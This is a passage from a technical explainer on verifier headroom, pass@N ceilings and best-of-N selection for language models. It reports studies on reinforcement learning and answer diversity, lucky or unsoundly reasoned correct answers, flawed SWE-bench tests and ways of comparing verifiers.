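The accurate and the repetitive generator both have 3 points of headroom, and the verifier gains 1.2 points with either, so a better verifier would help neither much. The accurate generator has almost no room to improve on this benchmark, but the repetitive one still fails on a third of the problems. To improve, it needs to produce more varied answers, which could come from a higher temperature, different prompts, a second model or a change in training.

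A low ceiling can mean that the answers are too alike or that the problems are too hard for the generator. One way to check is to sample the same number of answers again with more variety. If the ceiling rises, a lack of variety was at least part of the cause.

### What training does to the ceiling

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes successful attempts more likely, but it can also make answers more alike. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found that pass@1 can rise while pass@N at large N stays level or falls. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives two reasons for this. A problem on which every attempt fails provides no success to reinforce, and rare solutions can disappear as training concentrates on the most productive approaches. But it also argues that training on a suitable curriculum can extend the range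 of problems a model can solve.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured the effect on 120 AIME problems by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning, using 512 samples per problem. They also built a hybrid that writes with the base model but uses the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differ, which was about 4% of the time.

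| Samples | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Training nearly doubled pass@1 but left pass@256 unchanged, so the gap between them shrank from 51 points to 42. Someone who returns a single answer still benefits, because the first answer is now more likely to be correct. Training had already provided part of the gain that a verifier could have offered.

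The trained model's responses had also become more alike. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model 3.2. Selection depends on the final answers, and the number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. With 16 samples, the vote solved 20 of the 120 problems for the base model, with a ceiling of 36, and 31 for the trained model, with a ceiling of 48. The headroom was therefore 16 problems before training and 17 after, so the similar openings had not reduced what a verifier could gain with 16 samples.

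The hybrid's results complicate the view that reinforcement learning merely trades variety for accuracy. It kept most of the gain in pass@1, yet its pass@256 was 6.1 points above the trained model's (95% interval: 0.8 to 11.0). Its 5.9-point lead over the base model was less certain because the interval just included zero. A larger pair of models, based on Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern. These results show that a model can keep most of the benefit of training without the trained model's lower ceiling, though Zhang and colleagues caution that they don't prove that lost variety caused that lower ceiling.

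He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, traced the problem to which solutions training reinforces. They trained a model to write Lean proofs with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Training improved pass@N substantially up to 16 samples but lowered it at large N. When they compared the probabilities of correct proofs before and after training, they found that GRPO usually made correct proofs more likely if they were already likely, but almost never did so for the rarest ones, which are the proofs that raise the ceiling at large N.

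Their remedy gives a correct proof a smaller reward if the model was already likely to write it. The most probable proof in a group gets about three quarters of the full reward, and the rarest gets nearly all of it. This raised pass@N at large N but slightly lowered pass@1. In one pass through 9,600 training problems, the untrained model solved 7,707, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version trained with the new reward solved 8,065.

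Reinforcement learning can raise the ceiling. The inverse-reasoning study continued training its generator on new Countdown puzzles. On puzzles that the original generator solved at most a quarter of the time, further reinforcement learning raised pass@32 from 64% to 79%. Training instead on reasoning that the inverse model had worked out backwards from correct answers raised it to as much as 87%, though with a slightly lower pass@1. Part of the advantage came from puzzles that the generator had never solved in 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning had no correct solutions to reinforce on these puzzles, but the inverse model produced usable reasoning for 30% of them.

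Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions can also lower the ceiling, as Cobbe and colleagues reported and Dang and colleagues later found too. Dang and colleagues recovered almost all of the loss by averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the model. Unlike raising the temperature, this also improved pass@1. On MATH-500, it made selection among many samples 5% to 7% more accurate.

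Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen-1.5 family judge their own GSM8K answers, train on the ones they accepted, and repeat the process. After two or three rounds, filtering answers by the models' own judgements added almost nothing, although the models still got many questions wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@N had risen at small N and fallen at large N. Song and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't recognise rare correct answers, so each round of training removed more of them.

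### A harder benchmark can restore the room

Saturation depends on both the generator and the benchmark. Liu's experiment shows how much one generator's headroom can vary between benchmarks. Each pool contains 12 answers from Qwen3-235B. The consensus column shows the result of choosing the answer that most models in a panel of four agreed on.

| Benchmark | Problems | Vote | Consensus | Ceiling | Headroom in points |
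|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 3.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 5.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 13.7 |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 19.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 20.0 |

With the same generator and panel, consensus gained half a point on GSM8K and 7.2 points on OlympiadBench. The trained verifier that did best on MATH-500 gained only 2 of the 500 problems there, but 6 of the 30 on AIME 2024.

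MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question, also has little headroom, but not because the model was already accurate. The vote was right less than half the time, and on 51% of the questions none of the 12 answers was correct. Twelve random guesses among ten options would include the right one 72% of the time, so the generator must have kept repeating the same wrong options or failed to give a readable answer. Unreadable answers are a plausible cause because the scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and AIME look low for a model of this size.

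More headroom does not guarantee a larger gain. On GPQA, all four trained verifiers, three of them specialized in mathematics, scored below the vote despite almost 20 points of headroom. Song and colleagues found a similar contrast between tasks when Qwen-2-72B checked its own answers. It gained 2.3 points on GSM8K and 17.0 points on small Sudoku puzzles, where its pass@1 was only 8.8%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it gained less than one point from a pass@1 of 41.5%. A model can check a completed Sudoku against the rules, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

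## Does the ceiling count answers that are right by luck?

Yes, pass@N counts a problem as solved if at least one candidate matches the answer key, whether the generator worked out, guessed or memorized the answer. Pass@1 also includes lucky answers, but only in proportion to how often they occur. If a generator can only guess at a problem and is right one time in ten, its expected score on that problem is 0.1 by pass@1 and 0.57 by pass@8.

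### Blind guessing

A generator that picks one of m options at random on each try picks the right one at least once in N tries with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)^N.

| Possible answers | 1 try | 8 tries | 16 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 25.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 6 options | 16.7% | 76.7% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| 10 options | 10.0% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 100.0% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in AIME | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 64.1% |

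Video-Holmes questions have six options, so eight blind guesses would give a ceiling of 76.7%. Qwen3.5-27B's ceiling with eight samples was 78.8%, only 2.1 points higher, so that ceiling alone is hardly any evidence that the generator understood the videos.

The generator wasn't guessing blindly, since its single samples were right 55.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a guesser. *Selecting or Solving?* reports a ceiling of 82.5% with 16 samples, below the guesser's 94.6%. The ceiling is lower because the generator tends to repeat its answers, including the wrong ones.

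The generator could still have guessed on many questions. A generator that knew the answer to 49% of the questions, guessed blindly on 39%, and always gave the same wrong answer on the other 12% would have a pass@1 of 55.5% and a ceiling of 78.9%, almost the same as the real values. The match isn't perfect, since voting wouldn't help this generator and its ceiling with 16 samples would be about 86%. But all 23 points of its headroom would come from lucky guesses, and a verifier could gain them only by working out the answers itself.

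### Listing common answers

Open-ended questions are harder to answer by guessing, but many benchmarks reuse a small set of answers. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a baseline that counts the answers in a benchmark's training set and submits the k most common ones for every test question, without reading the question. It compares this baseline with the samples that Brown and colleagues had drawn for 128 MATH problems.

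With 1,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a ceiling of 97% and the list had 73%. Ten samples from the model plus 990 answers from the list reached 91%. The first ten samples therefore accounted for 18 of the 24 points between the two ceilings.

Yona and colleagues rescale the ceiling to show how far it exceeds guessing:

normalised coverage = (model's ceiling − list's ceiling) / (1 − list's ceiling)

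This gives 0.89 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. All the Pythia models scored below zero, meaning the list beat them. One Pythia model with 160 million parameters had risen from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, which could look like hidden mathematical ability. On a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the list beat even much stronger models once k was large enough.

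The list is a demanding baseline because its k answers are all different, while a model often repeats itself. A model that scores below it may still solve some problems properly. Yona and colleagues checked this by reading ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best of the models below the baseline, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In a problem about two cyclists, the model wrote 10 = 4x, concluded that x = 5, and gave the correct answer of 5 miles. Brown and colleagues read mostly sound answers, but those came from a stronger model on easier problems.

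### Checking the reasoning by hand

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct answers. They used 90 problems from AIME, 100 from MATH and 100 from Omni-MATH, which is olympiad-level. The answers came from three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen2.5-Math models specialized in mathematics, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

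The annotators went through each solution step by step and marked it unsound if it had any of these faults:

- **Jump in reasoning:** the solution leaves out essential steps. One answer from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct contained no intermediate calculations at all.
- **Logical error:** the solution misapplies a rule, contradicts itself or relies on an unjustified assumption. One assumed three values of an unknown function without giving a reason.
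- **Calculation error:** the arithmetic or algebra is wrong, even if another mistake cancels it out. One solution gave ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.32, when it is about 3.85.
- **Conceptual error:** the solution misunderstands the problem or a mathematical concept.

Annotators could ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer.

Harder benchmarks had a larger share of correct answers with unsound reasoning. On AIME, the general-purpose models produced more of them than the specialized ones. Even the smallest Qwen2.5-Math model had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. At every N, accuracy was lower after the human check than before it, so drawing more samples didn't solve the problem.

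Wang and colleagues then compared pass@N with best-of-N on AIME, using Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct as the generator and a reward model of the same size. When they graded only final answers, pass@N was far above best-of-N. The gap shrank noticeably when they removed unsound answers, because these made up a larger share of pass@N than of the reward model's picks.

Suppose the ceiling is 80 out of 100 problems and the verifier gets 60 right, for a gap of 20. On 14 of the 80 problems, every candidate with the right answer reached it through unsound reasoning, as did 4 of the verifier's 60 correct picks. If only sound solutions count, the ceiling is 66, the verifier scores 56, and the gap is 10. The other 10 points of the original gap came from solutions that a careful verifier should reject.

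This result comes from one generator, one reward model and 90 problems. Wang and colleagues also didn't test models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

### Long-reasoning models do it too

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 32 questions, chosen because a small model had answered each correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. The small model was trained from Qwen3-4B-Base by rewarding correct final answers. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini.

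These rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, and newer models may do better. Mang and colleagues are also stricter than Wang and colleagues, because they count as errors slips that don't affect the answer and gaps in rigour, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero.

On AIME 2024, the small model reached a correct answer by sound reasoning on only 26.7% of problems, even with 1,024 samples per problem. This sound ceiling was 31.2 points below the ordinary one, and it began to level off at around 64 samples while the ordinary ceiling kept rising. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). Training the model with rewards for its reasoning raised the sound ceiling to 62.6%, which was still 21.3 points below the trained model's ordinary ceiling.

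Besides guessing at random, a model can be right without sound reasoning when the correct answer is already among its most likely answers before it works through the problem. Mang and colleagues made the small model answer immediately and found the correct answer among its 64 most likely ones for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different random numbers would include the correct answer only 6.4% of the time. For problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without any derivation, the correct answer was among the 64 in 83% of cases.

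Mang and colleagues think memorized training data probably raises the ceiling, though they haven't proved it. A remembered answer raises the ceiling on an old benchmark but doesn't help with new problems. Comparing the ceiling with random guessing wouldn't reveal memorization.

### A ceiling that requires sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this requirement into a metric called CoT-Pass@K. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning. The formula is the usual estimator with a stricter count:

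CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where G is the number of stored answers and D the number with both a correct final answer and correct reasoning. In the earlier example, 2 of 16 answers were correct and the estimated pass@8 was 0.767. If only one of the two is sound, CoT-Pass@8 is 0.5.

Wen and colleagues use a language model with 8 billion parameters to check the reasoning in each solution three times. They report results when one approval is enough, when a majority is needed, and when all three are.

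They compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. The original model's ordinary pass@K caught up with the trained model's as K grew and sometimes overtook it, as in the studies described above. But the trained model's CoT-Pass@K stayed higher on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Some of the original model's high ceiling therefore came from correct answers reached through unsound reasoning. In one AIME problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, its solution wrongly treated the rhombus as a square and misplaced the intersection of the diagonals, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

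The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and another competition set. Wen and colleagues also compared the long-reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a version that had further reinforcement learning. The two had similar results on AIME at large K by either measure.

CoT-Pass@K can still count a problem as solved by luck, because one mistaken approval is enough. Suppose a problem has 20 correct answers with unsound reasoning, and the judge approves each with probability 10%. It will approve at least one of them 88% of the time. Requiring three approvals of the same answer would cut this to 2% if the judge's errors were independent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes, and they checked many verdicts by hand, especially on problems where it had rejected every correct answer. That is a good way to find wrongful rejections but not wrongful approvals.

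### When the grader is wrong

Grading errors inflate the ceiling in the same way. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, pass@1 rises by at most one percentage point. But if the errors are independent, a pool of 100 wrong answers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing at least one that the grader accepts.

Real errors are rarely independent, since a weak test suite accepts the same bug every time. This concentrates the inflation on tasks with weak tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched SWE-bench Verified for such tasks. They had a language model write subtly wrong versions of the reference patch that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests also covered code that the old ones never ran.

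The top 30 agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task required converting a password to text, but the original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to the reference patch's behaviour. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an even higher rate of wrong patches, 26.8%. Its auditor looked for tests that the reference patch passes and the agent's patch fails. Such a test proves that the patches behave differently, but the difference isn't always an error.

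These rates are for individual patches, but the ceiling depends on whether a task's pool contains at least one correct patch. A task should still count toward the ceiling if ten patches pass and only one is truly correct, but not if its only passing patch is wrong. The ceilings of 76% to 84% reported earlier for SWE-bench Verified are therefore probably too high, but the audits don't show by how much.

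Over-strict tests have the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that enforced details the task didn't specify. One test suite imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed.

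If the tests reject every correct patch in a pool, the task counts as unsolved and no verifier can recover it. If one patch happens to use the name the tests require, the task counts toward the ceiling, but a verifier has no basis for choosing that patch over the other correct ones. A wrong answer key in mathematics can be even more misleading. If one candidate makes the same mistake as the key, the problem counts toward the ceiling, and a verifier that picks the correct answer is marked wrong.

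Agents pass many of the flawed tasks anyway. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the top ten agents together solve 91% of SWE-bench Verified. That leaves about 45 tasks unsolved, so together they must have solved at least 35 or so of the 82 flawed tasks. Memory probably explains part of this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning drew on memorized release notes that named a parameter the tests required.

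Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space when the hidden test required two. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a repaired version of the benchmark that revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

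### When a correct answer is enough

If the user only needs the right answer, sound reasoning doesn't matter as long as someone can check the answer itself. For example, a factor of a large number is equally useful whether the generator calculated it or guessed it, because one division confirms it. In such cases a verifier can reach the ordinary ceiling, which counts lucky answers.

For most competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the final answer is hard to check without solving the problem, so a verifier has to rely mainly on the written reasoning. A verifier that judges reasoning better would be less likely to pick an answer reached by unsound reasoning, though it could still do so by luck or by solving the problem independently. The sound ceiling is therefore a better guide to what such a verifier could gain on these tasks. It is also the right measure when people need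 the reasoning itself, for example in a proof or a worked solution for students.

### How to allow for luck

The easiest precaution is to report a guessing baseline at the same N, as above for Video-Holmes. Rescaling the ceiling as Yona and colleagues do doesn't always help. With 16 samples on Video-Holmes, the rescaled ceiling would be negative even though the generator is far better than a guesser on a single attempt. Using fewer samples, or questions with many possible answers, is better.

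Another remedy is to count a question only if several sampled answers are correct, as with the reliability thresholds described earlier. On six-option questions, a blind guesser gets at least one of eight answers right 76.7% of the time, at least two 39.5% of the time, and at least four only 3.1% of the time. But a threshold also excludes rare sound solutions, which are the ones a good verifier could recover. If four of eight answers are correct, the correct answer already wins or ties the majority vote, so a threshold that high leaves almost no gain over voting to measure. Requiring several correct answers also doesn't detect memorized answers or wrong answers that pass weak tests.

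Auditing a sample avoids these difficulties but takes more work. The most useful problems to check are those where the pool contains a correct candidate and the verifier missed it. An auditor reads the correct candidates for each problem until one proves sound, since one sound solution is enough to keep the problem in the ceiling. If 20 of 50 such problems have no sound solution, about 40% of the misses are not real opportunities, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 54%. A sample of the verifier's successes needs the same check, because some of those will be unsound too.

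For code, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) automates much of this work. Language models from two families examined the passing patches among eight samples per task, without seeing the reference patch or the tests. If they judged a patch wrong, they had to confirm the verdict with a counterexample. The study turned these counterexamples into 493 new tests on 143 tasks, and kept a test only if the reference patch and every patch not labelled wrong passed it. Two authors then reviewed 15 of the patches labelled wrong. One agreed with the label on 10 and the other on 12, so even a confirmed verdict needs some human checking.

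## What does the gap say about the quality of the verifier?

The gap alone is weak evidence about the quality of the verifier, because it also depends on how often the generator is right, how many answers it generates and how hard the problems are. The same verifier can therefore have a large gap on one benchmark and a small one on another.

### One verifier, two very different gaps

The gap depends on the generator as well as the verifier. The verifier from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. By the acceptance-rate formula from Iyengar, its accuracy levels off at 69.2% when single answers are right 20% of the time, and at 97.3% when they are right 80% of the time. The ceiling approaches 100% in both cases, so the gap is about 31 points with the weaker generator and about 3 with the stronger one.

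A useless verifier can have a gap smaller than 31 points. If it accepts answers at random, the answers it accepts are right as often as the generator's, so with a generator that is right 95% of the time, the gap is 5 points.

Reporting the share of the gap that a verifier closes doesn't solve the problem, because that share also depends on the generator. The 90/10 verifier closes 62% of the distance between pass@1 and the ceiling with the weaker generator and 86% with the stronger one, although it increases the odds of a correct answer ninefold with both.

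Real selectors show the same effect. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) had a language model choose among five answers from Qwen3.6-35B, a model of the same family. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, its choices were 3.5 points more accurate than the first answer and 8.2 points below the ceiling. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the gap to the ceiling was smaller, at 4.7 points, even though its choices were 1.7 points less accurate than the first answer.

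The GPQA gap was small because all five answers were the same in 88% of the pools. With a smaller generator, Qwen3.5-9B, that share rose to 94%, and the ceiling was less than one point above the accuracy of the first answer. Hu concludes that how much selection can help depends on the task, the model and the sampling settings together.

### When the evidence cannot settle the question

The ceiling depends on the answer key, which a verifier doesn't have. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) describes the ideal verifier without the key as one that returns the candidate with the highest expected score given the evidence. Suppose three candidates give different answers, and the evidence makes them 50%, 30% and 15% likely to be correct. A pool like this contains a correct answer 95% of the time, but the ideal verifier picks it only 50% of the time. The gap is 45 points even though the verifier makes no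 errors of judgement.

In the extreme case, the evidence looks the same whichever candidate is correct. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) argues that if two situations produce the same observations, a selector behaves the same way in both, so it can't be right more than half the time in both.

Usually the evidence favours one candidate without proving it correct. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) derives a general limit for two equally likely cases that call for different choices:

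average accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any possible observation. It is 0 when the evidence is useless and 1 when it is conclusive. Suppose exactly one of two programs, A and B, is correct, and a certain line appears in a log 80% of the time if A is correct and 20% of the time if B is. Then TV is 0.6, and no verifier that sees only this log can be right more than 80% of the time, although the pass@N ceiling is 100%.

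More computation doesn't help a verifier when the evidence is missing. Emadi illustrates this with two causal models that produce data with exactly the same correlation. In one, X influences Y, and in the other, Y influences X. If the correlation is 0.6 and someone sets X to 5, the average of Y becomes 3 under the first model and stays at 0 under the second. No amount of such data would let a verifier choose between the answers "3" and "0". That choice requires an experiment, or an assumption about which variable comes first.

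In mathematics, the question determines the answer, so a strong enough verifier can work it out. A gap there reflects the verifier's limited ability more than missing information. Missing information matters more for code, where a hidden test may require behaviour that the task description doesn't specify, and for agents whose transcripts omit the check that would show whether they succeeded.

### Choosing an answer or working it out

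A verifier can also score well by solving the problem itself instead of judging the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* separates the two on five benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about videos: Video-Holmes, TempCompass, MLVU-Test, VRBench and EgoSchema. The procedure is simple:

1. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, looks at up to 64 frames from the video and answers the question eight times.
2. A verifier looks at frames from the same video, sees which options the generator chose, and picks one.
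3. The same verifier answers the question from its frames with the candidates withheld.

The Selection Increment is the accuracy in step 2 minus the accuracy in step 3, and it measures how much the candidates helped the verifier. The table shows it for five verifiers on Video-Holmes, where a single sample was right 55.6% of the time, the vote scored 58.9% and the ceiling was 78.8%.

| Verifier | Candidates withheld | Candidates shown | Selection Increment | Compared with the vote |
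|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Phi-3.5-Vision, the weakest verifier, gained the most from the candidates but still had the lowest accuracy, 51.8%, which is below that of a random pick from the pool. It improved by 19 points over its own answers only because the generator was much better at these questions. Picking at random would have improved on those answers by 23 points. The Selection Increment therefore doesn't measure verifier quality either, and the study warns against using it that way, but it does help explain where a verifier's accuracy comes from.

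The two strongest verifiers ran on four of the benchmarks, always with answers from the same generator:

| Benchmark | Headroom (approx.) | Verifier | Vote | Verifier's accuracy | Gain over the vote | Selection Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRBench | 6 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | 87.8% | −3.3 | +3.7 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.9% | 89.3% | −1.6 | +4.0 |
| TempCompass | 11 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | 87.2% | +7.9 | −1.1 |
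| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.1% | 88.5% | +9.4 | +1.2 |
| MLVU-Test | 14 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 73.2% | 74.0% | +0.8 (not significant) | +5.7 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.9% | 70.9% | −2.0 (not significant) | +11.2 |
| Video-Holmes | 20 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.1% | 61.9% | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 62.0% | +3.1 | +7.9 |

Headroom didn't predict the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 9.4 points over the vote on TempCompass, where headroom was about 11 points, but scored 2.0 points below the vote on MLVU-Test, where headroom was about 14. It gained only 3.1 points on Video-Holmes, which had the most headroom. Its selection gap was roughly 2 points on TempCompass, 8 on VRBench, 16 on MLVU-Test and 17 on Video-Holmes, so the same verifier working with the same generator could look excellent or poor depending on the benchmark.

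The TempCompass result came mostly from the models solving the questions themselves. Muse Spark 1.1 was slightly more accurate there when it never saw the candidates, so the eight samples didn't help it. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave some correct answers that weren't in the pool. Counting those as failures lowers its score from 88.5% to 84.3%, which leaves a gain of about 5 points over the vote. On Video-Holmes, the same adjustment cuts its gain from 3.1 to 1.8 points, which is no longer statistically significant after the study corrects for multiple comparisons.

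The earlier finding that no verifier beat a vote above about 87% rests on two sets of answers: the VRBench set, where the vote scored 91%, and a set of TempCompass answers written by Muse Spark 1.1, where it scored 87.5%. As the verifier on the TempCompass set, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.4 points below the vote, although it had gained 7.9 points on the answers from Qwen3.5-27B.

Another possible explanation for the Muse result is that the model was checking its own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helps more when the verifier comes from a different model family. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2%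 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Apart from Video-Holmes, the headroom on the benchmarks in the study's main comparison ranged only from about 6 to 14 points, too narrow a range to rule out a relationship. The study also doesn't explain the failure on MLVU-Test, where the vote was far from saturated and both verifiers were capable. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the verifiers judged final answers without seeing the reasoning behind them, so a reward model that reads a written proof might behave differently.

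The gap measures how much accuracy is missing, but finding the cause requires examining the verifier's choices. On EgoSchema, the study's weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, chose option A more often than A was correct, by 4.4 points when it saw 16 frames and by 8.0 points when it saw 48. For the more capable verifiers, the two rates differed by no more than 1.4 points.

### Comparing verifiers on one stored pool

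The simplest way to compare verifiers fairly is to have them all choose from the same stored answers. The ceiling, the vote and the mix of easy and hard problems are then identical, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the verifiers choose. Hu did this with 2,888 pools of five programs from LiveCodeBench, counting how often each selector replaced a wrong first answer with a correct one and how often it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

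| How the program is chosen | Accuracy | Wrong first answers fixed | Correct first answers lost | Gap to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 72.3% | 0 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Language model from another family or of another size | 74.3% | 175 | 118 | 9.8 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 | 9.0 |
| Language model from the same family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 | 8.2 |
| Public tests supplied with the task | 80.5% | 235 | 0 | 3.6 |
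| Perfect selector | 84.1% | 339 | 0 | 0 |

The generated tests and the same-family model have similar gaps but behave differently. The model changed many answers, often wrongly, while the tests rarely changed any. At least one program passed the generated tests in only 36% of cases, and in the rest the system usually kept the first answer.

Hu therefore also compared each test suite's verdicts with the official ones, program by program. The public tests agreed with the official result 93% of the time, and the generated tests only 53% of the time. On a correlation measure where 1 means perfect verdicts and 0 means chance, the public tests scored 0.83 and the generated tests 0.25. Besides often giving no usable verdict, the generated tests were thus unreliable when they did give one.

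The public tests come with the task and may overlap with the official tests. Other verifiers may lack this advantage, so Hu treats the public tests' result as an upper limit for a practical verifier.

### Allowing for how many candidates are correct

A stored pool makes comparisons between verifiers fair, but the scores still depend on the generator. Counting only mixed problems doesn't completely remove the generator's influence, because one mixed pool may contain a single correct answer and another seven.

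The table shows how the 90/10 verifier performs on pools of eight answers. If it rejects all eight, it picks one at random. The last two columns show how common each kind of pool is when single answers are right 20% or 80% of the time.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Random pick | 90/10 verifier | Share of pools at 20% | Share of pools at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 64.7% | 33.6% | 0.0% |
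| 2 | 25.0% | 80.2% | 29.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 87.2% | 14.7% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 91.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 94.6% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 75.0% | 96.9% | 0.1% | 29.4% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 16.8% |

Even on mixed problems alone, the same verifier scores 76% with the weaker generator and 97% with the stronger one, but within any single row its accuracy is the same for both. Splitting the results by the number of correct candidates therefore separates the verifier's ability from the composition of the pools, as long as the verifier's error rates don't change.

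Zhou and colleagues gave verifiers eight answers per problem, four correct and four wrong where possible, and grouped the problems by difficulty. The verifiers recognised a larger share of the correct answers on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

One reason verifiers reject correct answers is that they often solve the problem themselves and compare the result with the candidate, and their own solution may be wrong. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

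The balanced pools also showed where a stronger verifier helps. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also much better at verifying, but on hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy soon levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. A plain selection gap would have mixed these differences in verification with the effect of having few correct candidates on hard problems.

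### Pairs and best-of-K curves

Showing the verifier one correct and one wrong answer to the same question also removes the influence of pool composition. A random choice is right half the time, whichever generator wrote the answers. If it broke ties at random, the 90/10 verifier would choose correctly 90% of the time, whether the generator's single-sample accuracy was 20% or 80%.

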